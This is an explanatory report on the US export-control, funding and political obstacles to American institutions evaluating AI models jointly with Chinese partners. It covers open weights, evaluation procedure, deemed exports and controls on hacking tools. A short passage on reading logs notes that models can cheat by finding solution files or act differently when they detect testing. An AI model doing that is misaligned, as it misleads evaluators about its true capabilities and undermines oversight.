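# US Legal and Political Limits on Joint AI Evaluation with Chinese Institutions

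## What a joint evaluation of a public AI model involves

A joint evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test that two institutions design, run or interpret together. American government bodies, universities, nonprofits and companies can test many leading Chinese models on their own, because anyone can download them. Doing the same work with a Chinese institution can create legal and political problems, because US export controls may cover what the American side hands over, the Chinese side may be on a government blacklist, federal grants can carry conditions about China, and members of Congress look into such ties.

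There are still reasons to want a Chinese partner. The US and Chinese governments both recognise that AI could help people break into computers or misuse biology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* argues that talks between them will produce little unless each has institutions that can test models and agree with their counterparts on what counts as dangerous.

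### Open weights

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish theirs. As Axios explained in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users can then modify the model, remove its safety controls, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task) and run it without a commercial provider.

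GLM-5.3, developed by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), is a good example. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026) that only selected security partners got access under a tiered programme, and that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over the model once it released the weights.

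The weights are now on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows that users can download them without approval. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one extra condition for businesses that sell access to the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters and about 410,000 downloads in a month.

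### How an evaluation runs

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's January 2026 draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a finer breakdown. The Network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore, but not China.

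Evaluators start by choosing a risk, such as whether a model could help a hacker, and narrowing it to something they can measure. For example, ExploitBench, a public set of test tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a real flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to running any code the attacker chooses.

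Evaluators can take test items from a public set like this one or write their own. Writing them costs more, but developers may have trained the model on public items, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score too high. The International Network therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private.

The evaluators also need test software, which feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and scores what it does. Much of this software is public. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a package named Inspect, and Singapore has one named Moonshot, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

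A model may fail a task only because the prompt was poor or a tool was missing. Elicitation is the prompting, tool-building and fine-tuning that evaluators use to get the model to perform as well as it can. It is slow, experimental work, and small changes in the set-up can greatly affect the results. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of hacking puzzles by about 39%. More elaborate prompts mostly lowered the scores too. The International Network advises evaluators to experiment on some of the test questions and keep others unseen for the final run, so that they don't tune their set-up to the questions they report on.

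The final run produces scores and logs of all the model's inputs and outputs. Software can score tasks with checkable answers. Human graders or a second model score the rest, but model judges are unreliable. According to UK AISI, the two judge models in the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe disagreed with human graders in roughly 23% and 28% of cases.

People need to read the logs to interpret the results, because a model can cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. A high score can also overstate what a model could do in real conditions. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The network had no active defenders and the test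 had no penalty for tripping an alarm, so success is weak evidence that the model could attack a well-guarded network. Finally, the evaluators publish the scores and decide whether to include the method, the test items and the logs.

### Testing a Chinese model without a Chinese partner

None of these steps requires contact with China once the weights are public. The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint evaluation of a Chinese model by an American and a British partner. UK AISI has also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

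The Chinese developer Z.ai has also tested GLM-5.3 on an American benchmark, ExploitBench, using an American coding tool, Claude Code. The GLM-5.3 model card lists scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, and UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% and 32% for the same models. Z.ai describes its ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3, so it may not have measured the other two scores independently. Still, the two sides can place models on one scale using only public material.

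The separation is less complete before a developer releases the weights, because an evaluator has to use a hosted copy and every test item goes to whoever runs the server. If that is the developer, it can see the items and could keep them. UK AISI and CAISI first published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for releasing the weights. They said they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Similarly, the GLM-5.3 card includes a score from an outside evaluator, Proximal, dated 14 August, two weeks before the weights were released. Proximal presumably accessed the model through Z.ai.

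### What passes between partners

When institutions evaluate a model together, they have to share material with each other. Seah and colleagues describe a test of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in which nine members of the International Network shared tasks, tools and grading instructions. France contributed one set of tasks, and Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools they needed. The partners translated the material into eight languages. The tools were hard to translate because they are code, so the partners had to agree on which parts to leave untranslated. Singapore then ran the fraud and data-leak tests and sent the others instructions for grading, while Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. No Chinese institution took part, although one of the eight languages was Mandarin. The United States, which had led the Network's first pilot test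 with Britain and Singapore in November 2024, did not take part either.

An American–Chinese evaluation could involve the same kinds of exchange and a few more:

| What can pass | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Weights | The public file, or a version that one partner has fine-tuned and not published |
| Public test items | Tasks anyone can obtain, such as ExploitBench |
| Unpublished test items | Tasks an evaluator keeps private, such as the private benchmarks of UK AISI and CAISI or Z.ai's in-house coding test |
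| Test software | Public packages such as Inspect, or an institution's own unpublished code |
| Elicitation know-how | Prompts, settings, tool designs and fine-tuning methods, in writing or in conversation |
| Computing access | Use of a partner's chips, or of a model on a partner's servers |
| Results | Scores, full logs, and any new software flaws the model has found |
| People | Visiting researchers, shared staff, meetings and calls |
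| Money | Grants, fees, travel costs, payment for computing |

Sharing one of these can mean sharing another. A full log records what the evaluators put into the model, so a partner who receives the logs of a private test also receives the test items. An engineer can pass on know-how, such as a good elicitation method, in a phone call without sending a file. Computing access matters because models can be very large. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, so a small institute may have to borrow a partner's machines.

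Newly found flaws are probably the most sensitive item in the table, because anyone who learns of one before the software's maintainers fix it can use it to break in. A hacking test on old, repaired software turns up nothing new, but some evaluators, including Irregular, also test models on real targets, where a capable model can find flaws that nobody has fixed. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and rates over 1,000 of them as critical or high severity.

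### The American and Chinese evaluators

CAISI is the obvious American party. According to Asia Society, it has the most expertise in testing advanced models within the US government. It cannot license or block a model, and its arrangements with American developers are voluntary. NIST's list of recent notices shows assessments of four Chinese models from 2026: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The newest notices use "Super Intelligence" where older ones use "AI", and they call the centre CAISSI. The Kimi K3 assessment and most of the others use the older name.

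Outside government, nonprofits, universities and companies also test AI models. The International Network recommends a protocol for testing AI agents from METR, a nonprofit. Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench, and researchers at Princeton study how reliably AI agents perform. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on that work. The companies include both model developers and specialist security firms. A federal agency, a university partly funded by federal grants and a nonprofit that takes no government money face different rules.

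China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and does not test models itself. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", as *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers) notes. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina) lists eight member institutions, with Tsinghua University as the main contact point. At the launch, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, noted that CnAISDA claimed government backing but officials had not yet publicly endorsed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the backing as real and attributes it mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions.

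Most of the members are close to the state. The newsletter classes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as state-backed laboratories. It classes the China Center for Information Industry Development as a government-affiliated think tank, along with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Institute of Automation belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the remaining two members, Tsinghua and Peking University, are public universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are the most likely partners for testing, since AI Frontiers names both as evaluating AI systems for risk. BAAI has mainly brought people together. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published by IAPS, describes its safety forums with foreign speakers and its part in the International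 Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mostly Chinese and Western scientists. BAAI is also on the US government's Entity List, which would complicate any role for it.

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise and is not a state body. In 2025 it wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are companies. They know their own models best and have the most to gain from a flattering result. American critics doubt that a developer's status as a company settles whether it has ties to the state. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has one annex on state support for Chinese developers and another on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

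Asia Society reports that US officials, including those at CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. It adds that pairing a US agency with a Chinese network makes it harder to work out who should talk to whom.

### Prohibitions, funding conditions and political pressure

An American institution that considers such a project can run into three kinds of obstacle, which people easily confuse.

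A legal prohibition applies no matter who is paying. The main prohibitions here come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign entities to which Americans may not send items covered by the EAR without a licence. Violations can lead to fines or prison. The rules apply to particular items and recipients, so whether a licence is needed may differ from one row of the table above to the next.

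A funding condition binds only those who take the money. An agency can require grant recipients to avoid or disclose dealings with certain Chinese institutions. A university laboratory may therefore be unable to join a project that is open to a privately funded nonprofit, even though neither would commit a crime by taking part.

Political pressure has no legal force. The recommendations in the House report of November 2026 bind nobody unless Congress or an agency acts on them. But a university may still drop a project with the Shanghai AI Laboratory after its lawyers have cleared it, because the university's president does not want to defend it before a committee.

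## What counts as published under US export rules

The EAR do not cover most information and software that anyone can already obtain, or most research results that the researchers are free to publish. An American institution needs no export licence to share such material, even with a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List. A narrower set of rules restricts activities, such as helping a foreign weapons programme, even when all the material involved is public. In most joint evaluations, though, the partners first need to determine whether the EAR cover the weights, code, test items and know-how they want to share.

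### Items, technology and exports

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines an "item" as "commodities, software, and technology". Software means one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is information necessary for developing, producing, using, operating, installing or repairing an item, or for a few similar activities. It can take any form, including a conversation or something a visitor sees on a screen.

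Test programs are clearly software, as are the scripts and simulated networks of a hacking test. A list of general-knowledge questions is harder to classify. It may not be technology at all, because nobody needs it to build or run a model, but a developer could use the questions to improve its next model, which makes them look more like information for development. Elicitation know-how is more likely to count as technology, because it is information about how to operate a model. Fine-tuning methods are the most likely to count. Under a note to the definition of technology, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the information needed for the change is technology for developing the new item.

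An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, including by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country can also count, as a "deemed export".

Section 734.3 of the EAR covers all items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign items made with American parts or technology. Items from China can therefore be subject to the EAR. If a laboratory in Beijing sends an unpublished test program to a partner in Maryland, the program is subject to the EAR while it is in Maryland, and sending back a corrected copy is an export.

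The same section lists what the EAR exclude. For information and software, the list in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* includes published material, the results of fundamental research, teaching in catalogue courses and the contents of open patents. The first two matter most for evaluations, and their current wording largely dates from a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2016).

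The exclusions for published material and fundamental research don't help with computing access, because chips are commodities. BIS tightened the rules on chips in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. GLM-5.3 can run on fewer than twenty, but the threshold counts all the computing the data centre supplies to such companies, not just the computing used for one test. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to either exclusion.

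An item that is subject to the EAR does not always need a licence. BIS puts the more sensitive items on its Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). All other items subject to the EAR are designated EAR99. An exporter can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or BIS restricts the intended use. Most ordinary test code is probably EAR99, so losing an exclusion would matter little for work with an unlisted Chinese university but a great deal for work with a listed body such as BAAI.

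### Published information and software

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* mainly requires that the public can obtain the material "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries open to the public, conferences that anyone can attend, and websites are examples of ways to do this. A paid subscription also qualifies, but only if anyone who wants one can buy it.

GLM-5.3 did not meet this condition while only selected security partners had access, so it did not count as published until Z.ai released the weights. An American institute can now send a copy to anyone. The licence's extra condition for businesses probably makes no difference, because it restricts a commercial use rather than sharing the weights. A licence that forbade users to share the weights would be a more serious problem.

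If an American laboratory fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and keeps the result to itself, the new version is not published, even though the original is. The laboratory could post the new weights online and then share them freely. On this reading of the rules, posting them would not itself need a licence. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of official questions and answers formerly included in the regulations, explained that the EAR don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

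A benchmark on a public repository also counts as published. ExploitBench is one example, so an American and a Chinese team can both use it and discuss its tasks. If the American team writes extra tasks or changes the scoring code and keeps that work private, it does not count as published.

The regulation has two exceptions. One covers files that a machine tool can use to make a gun, which are unlikely to come up in AI evaluation. The other covers some encryption software, classified under ECCN 5D002, which remains subject to the EAR after publication unless the source code meets further criteria. This exception could apply to an evaluator who writes new encryption tools to test a model's codebreaking ability.

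A preprint is published as soon as it is on a public server. Before publication, the regulation also lets authors share a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that they intend to make public once a journal or conference accepts it. They can send it to co-authors, editors and reviewers, including foreign ones, and to researchers conducting fundamental research.

Suppose an American evaluator emails a private draft to one colleague in China. If the colleague is a co-author, or a university scientist doing open research on the same subject, the draft counts as published even though only two people have seen it. An engineer at Z.ai who has agreed to check a few numbers fits less well, being neither a co-author nor a journal reviewer and perhaps not doing fundamental research. The evaluator would then have to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, which depends on the work the draft came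 from, not on who reads it. In either case, the protection covers only what the authors intend to publish, so it would not cover a folder of secret test items attached to the same email.

### Fundamental research

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and widely shared in the field, and on which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The export rules do not cover technology or software that arises from such research and that the researchers intend to publish.

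It does not matter whether the researchers work at a university, a company or a government agency. In the old official answers, this held for a scientist who sends a paper to a foreign publisher, unless an employer or sponsor restricted publication. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

Many institutions review papers before release, and the regulation permits some kinds of review:

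- A check that publication would not damage patent rights, if it causes only a temporary delay.
- A sponsor's check that the paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information that the sponsor supplied.
- A federal agency's own clearance system for work by its scientists and engineers.

The last of these helps CAISI, which can put a report through internal clearance without losing the exclusion. A university laboratory that volunteers its work for government review is also covered once it releases the work in line with the review's outcome.

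The University of California advises its researchers that research is no longer fundamental if a sponsor's review includes deciding whether to withhold the results. Joint evaluations could easily run into this problem, because a Chinese developer that gives evaluators early access to a model may want to see the report before publication. If the developer may only remove its own trade secrets, the arrangement resembles the sponsor review that the rules permit, although a developer that pays for none of the work may not count as a sponsor. If it may also suppress a bad score, the American researchers are not free to publish and the fundamental research exclusion does not apply. The same is true if an American funder or a government partner can block publication.

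Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff that a project qualifies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. A private funder that bars Chinese nationals from a project as a precaution could therefore bring the project's unpublished results within the EAR. The regulation is less strict for research that the US government funds. Those results can still qualify once the researchers have satisfied any specific security controls the government imposed, provided they are then free to publish.

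Results that lose the exclusion regain it when the restrictions expire or the parties remove them. If an agreement lets a Chinese partner hold back a report for three months, the results do not qualify for the exclusion until those three months are over.

The exclusion covers what research produces, but under a note in the regulation it does not cover technology or software already subject to the EAR that someone releases in order to conduct the research. An American team that plans to publish every score from a study may therefore still need to check the rules before giving its Chinese partner the unpublished program that runs the tests. If the team also intends to publish the program, the rule on sharing with fellow researchers before publication may cover it.

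Logs are hard to classify because they are research output that also contains the test items. If the items are secret, calling the log a result does not exempt them from the export rules.

### The problem with secret test sets

Keeping test items private stops developers from training models on them, but it also removes the simplest legal basis for sharing the items with a foreign partner.

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), once researchers decide to restrict or protect some of the technology or software in their results, that material "becomes subject to the EAR" if it is of a kind the rules cover. For example, a team that builds 200 simulated computer networks for a hacking test can post them online and then discuss every detail with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the next generation of Chinese and American models may be trained on the answers. If the team keeps the networks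 private, the test stays useful, but sending it to Shanghai becomes an export.

The decision affects only the material the team withholds. A paper describing the method and reporting the scores is still excluded from the export rules, even if the 200 networks are not. Sending the networks may not require a licence if they are EAR99 and the partner is not on a restricted-party list. But stricter rules apply to some hacking and biology content.

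The rules are harder to apply to material that a team plans to publish later. Suppose the team intends to use the networks for one year and then retire and publish them. The rule on sharing before publication explicitly covers datasets sent to researchers doing fundamental research. But it describes material that will become public "if accepted for publication or presentation", which seems to fit a paper under review better than a test withheld for a year. The team has also chosen to restrict the material in the meantime. A written release date would strengthen its case much more than a general hope of publishing one day. BIS alone decides whether something is subject to the EAR, and an institution that is unsure can ask it for help.

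The partners can avoid the problem by not exchanging their secret test items. Each side can run its own private test on its own copy of an open-weight model and share only the scores. This is much less informative than a shared test. If the Americans report 60% and the Chinese report 35%, neither side can tell whether the tests differed in difficulty or one team was worse at eliciting the model's capabilities.

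### Joint protocols and standards work

In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, section 734.10 is now titled "Patents and standards-related activity". The same part, which sets the scope of the EAR, also contains the sections on published material and fundamental research.

A joint evaluation protocol might specify how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it can use and how to score the results. The case for treating the protocol as standards work is strongest if the partners draft it in a recognised standards organisation, for others to adopt. The case is weaker if two laboratories agree privately on how to run a single test, since they are only planning an experiment. It is also hard to extend the case to secret test items or unpublished code that the partners later use with the protocol.

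Publication is simpler for the protocol itself. CAISI posted its draft guide to benchmark evaluations online and invited comments, so Chinese researchers could read it on the same terms as everyone else. An American and a Chinese institution could develop a protocol the same way, by posting each draft before they discuss it. They would give up some privacy but would not need to work out whether their work counted as "standards-related activity".

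### Export controls on model weights

For almost two years the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The "E" stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as technology and not as software. The rule exempted models whose weights are public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, so it would not have stopped anyone from sharing a model such as GLM-5.3.

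On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials had orders not to enforce it and that a formal notice would follow. The notice took eighteen months, during which the entry stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the rule "remains legally in effect" (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking closed weights against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

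BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that tightened the controls on remote computing, and said it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, among other provisions.

Unpublished model weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, whether they are classed as technology or software. They are probably EAR99 unless another entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, so the need for a licence now depends mainly on who receives them and for what purpose.

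The government has also acted against individual models without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Customers used the models on Anthropic's servers and never received the weights, and lawyers have questioned whether such access is an export. A joint evaluation could raise the same issue if the American side let its Chinese partner use a closed American model, for instance to grade a Chinese model's answers. Using a second open-weight model as the grader would avoid the issue.

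## Unpublished test material and deemed exports

The EAR usually cover test code and know-how that an evaluator keeps private. The evaluator then needs to know when sharing this material counts as an export and whether that export needs a licence. Ordinary test code probably doesn't need one, but tests of dangerous capabilities can contain material that the United States controls tightly.

### Release and deemed exports

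Under section 734.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a release to a foreign person inside the United States, called a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's country. Section 734.15 defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either in the United States or abroad.

An engineer in Maryland who shows unpublished code to a visiting Chinese researcher on a shared screen has released it. Explaining an unpublished elicitation method in conversation can be a release too. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment as a form of release.

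How the rules treat access to a private code repository is less clear. If a colleague is given an account but never opens it, arguably nothing has been revealed. But anyone who shares a password, knowing that this will lead to a release that requires a licence, needs the same permission they would need to share the code itself.

Storing unclassified files on a foreign server is not an export if they have end-to-end encryption that meets government standards and nobody deliberately stores them in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An American team can back up its tests in Singapore on these terms. Encryption doesn't help when the team wants to share the tests with a Chinese partner, because a partner who has the key can read them.

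The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. This makes little difference to evaluators who work in Python, because they usually share programs as source code. Model weights don't fit either description well. Giving a private model to a Chinese colleague in the United States is a deemed export if weights are technology, as BIS assumed when it created the now-deleted ECCN 4E091, but not if they are software other than source code.

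BIS's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were born, and "protected individuals", such as people with refugee status or asylum. For everyone else, BIS uses their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese student on a visa counts as Chinese, while a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian.

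### A Chinese engineer on an American team

Suppose an American nonprofit employs Li, a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa. Its test software is private and designated EAR99. When Li reads the source code, the nonprofit makes a deemed export to China. The nonprofit needs no licence for Li to read, rewrite or discuss any of the code, because it could send the same code to most recipients in China without one.

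Suppose the nonprofit also has an unpublished laboratory method for producing a dangerous pathogen, which it uses to mark a model's answers. If sending the method to China would need a licence, showing it to Li needs one too. The nonprofit can apply for a licence, or it can keep Li away from the method and from meetings where colleagues discuss it. Li can still work on the rest of the test. If Li becomes a US permanent resident, the nonprofit can then share the method without a deemed-export licence.

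Taking an item out of the country, by contrast, is an ordinary export. If Li or an American colleague carries the method to Beijing on a laptop, the rules for exports to China apply even if the traveller shows it to no one there.

BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that many deemed-export licences involve scientific research, but that research using publicly available information needs no licence. An American evaluator that bars all Chinese nationals from its projects therefore goes well beyond what the EAR require, although federal funding may carry separate conditions on staff.

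### How to classify a test

Exporters normally classify their own items by comparing them with the entries on the Commerce Control List. They can also ask BIS for a classification, but under the Code of Federal Regulations they can't treat the answer as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

The questions and answers in a test need to be checked separately from the program that runs them. The same EAR99 program could run history questions, which the EAR probably don't cover because they aren't technology, or detailed questions about enriching uranium, which could be controlled.

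Classification also affects the exclusion for standards work. Software and technology released for a "standards-related activity" are outside the EAR if they are EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and the partners are working on a standard that is public or that they intend to make public. A few encryption and spacecraft items also qualify. The activity can be applying a standard as well as writing one, so partners who follow a published protocol can argue that the exclusion covers the ordinary test code the protocol requires. They cannot make that argument for the hacking tools that BIS controls for national security reasons.

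### Hacking tests

BIS created its controls on hacking tools in 2021 to carry out 2017 decisions by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The controls are based on the term "intrusion software", which means software designed to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that completes the last stage of an ExploitBench task could well meet this definition.

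Surprisingly, BIS does not control intrusion software itself under these entries. As BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain, the controls apply to the tools and know-how behind it:

| Unpublished material | Position under the cyber controls |
|---|---|
| A working exploit | EAR99 |
| A report that a product has a flaw | Not controlled |
| A scanner that finds flaws but doesn't exploit them | Not controlled |
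| Software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software | ECCN 4D004 |
| Information needed to develop intrusion software | ECCN 4E001.c |

The items in the last two rows need a licence for China unless an exception applies. The cyber controls alone do not stop an American evaluator from sending a newly found flaw and a working exploit for it to an unlisted Chinese laboratory, but the evaluator's notes on how it developed the exploit may need a licence. However, exploits for military use may come under the stricter rules on arms, and many hacking tools include encryption, which BIS controls separately.

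BIS wrote these answers before AI models could do much of this work, and it isn't obvious how the entries apply to AI tests. A general package such as Inspect is not designed for hacking, and is public anyway. But if a team writes private test software solely to help a model produce working exploits, BIS could regard it as specially designed to generate intrusion software, even though the team only wants to measure the model. The team could reply that the model generates the exploits and the test software only scores them. If model weights count as software, that reply would not work for a private copy of GLM-5.3 that the team had fine-tuned to write exploits.

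The licence exception in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* covers most deemed exports, so the nonprofit could show Li its notes on developing exploits without applying for a licence. The exception would not apply if Li were acting for a Chinese government body, or if the nonprofit knew that someone would use the notes to break into systems without permission.

The exception is much narrower for recipients in China. A private company there can receive controlled hacking tools for "vulnerability disclosure" or for responding to a cyber incident. Banks, insurers and medical institutions face fewer restrictions, but few of them test AI models. Government bodies, including government-operated research institutions and anyone acting on their behalf, can't receive the tools under the exception. BIS's definitions appear to cover public universities too. The exception is therefore probably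 unavailable for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua.

Vulnerability disclosure means working with the people responsible for fixing a flaw to get it fixed. If a model finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the evaluators can send their notes to the kernel's maintainers. Sharing the same notes with a Chinese laboratory for general research does not qualify as vulnerability disclosure, according to BIS's answers. The fundamental research exclusion may still apply if the partners intend to publish the results.

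The rules are less clear when the Chinese body responsible for a fix belongs to the government. A note to ECCN 4E001 excludes know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure, so sharing it should need no licence exception. But BIS states that exporting cybersecurity items to Chinese government bodies requires a licence even for that purpose. The two positions are consistent if the restriction applies to tools but not to know-how, although BIS does not say so.

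Whether a meeting requires a licence can also depend on who attends. BIS gives the example of an American who plans to train a foreign company's security staff and learns that foreign government officials and consultants to that government will also attend. The exception covers the company's staff, but the American needs a licence because of the officials and consultants. A private workshop in Beijing on hacking tests could also need one if a ministry sent observers.

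BIS does not treat it as an export when an American team runs a tool from a server in the United States. The team could use this setup to test a model against a simulated network in China and send its partner the scores. It would still need to check the full logs before sharing them, because they could contain controlled know-how.

### Biological, chemical, nuclear and military tests

The United States coordinates its controls on dangerous chemicals and biological agents with the Australia Group, an association of governments that does not include China. The controls also cover related equipment and technology. A general question about how viruses spread is unlikely to be controlled, but an unpublished, step-by-step answer key for producing a listed pathogen could be, because it contains information needed for production.

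Publishing the answer key online would normally take it outside the EAR, but would also give it to anyone who wanted to make the pathogen. The partners could instead agree on broad categories of risk and compare scores from separate tests. They could also share less dangerous questions that test related skills, if they were confident that success on these predicted success on the real task.

Test questions on nuclear technology can fall under the Energy Department's Part 810 regulations, "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities". These cover technology for producing special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium. The EAR exclude items that the Energy Department alone controls, so a BIS licence would not authorise an evaluator to share them. A team that writes detailed questions on enrichment or reprocessing has to check Part 810 separately.

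The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them. They would apply, for example, to a test that asks a model to improve a missile's guidance system and marks the answers against unpublished design data. CustomsMobile's *Release* reproduces the ITAR definition of a release, which resembles the one in the EAR and includes conversations and visual inspection.

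The EAR and the ITAR treat nationality differently. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. Because China is under a US arms embargo, an evaluator with military test data would have to check staff histories much more closely.

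### Help for weapons programmes and the Chinese military

While the rules above depend mainly on what an evaluator shares, Section 744.6 of the EAR depends on whom the work helps. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires Americans to get a licence before supporting chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or nuclear explosives, missiles or military intelligence in China. Support includes any contract, service or job that they know may assist or benefit one of these.

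The exclusion for published material applies to the limits on helping China make advanced chips, but the regulation states that it does not narrow the limits on weapons and military intelligence. An American who taught a Chinese military-intelligence unit to run ExploitBench would therefore need a licence, even though anyone can download the benchmark, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

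"US person" here includes US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, organisations formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. Li is therefore a foreign person under the deemed-export rule and a US person under this one. Federal employees are exempt when they support military intelligence as part of an authorised government programme, which could matter to CAISI but not to a private nonprofit.

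Two other rules restrict what Americans may send to the Chinese military. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* applies to any item subject to the EAR, so even ordinary EAR99 test code needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for Chinese military intelligence. Military intelligence here means every intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, including the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department.

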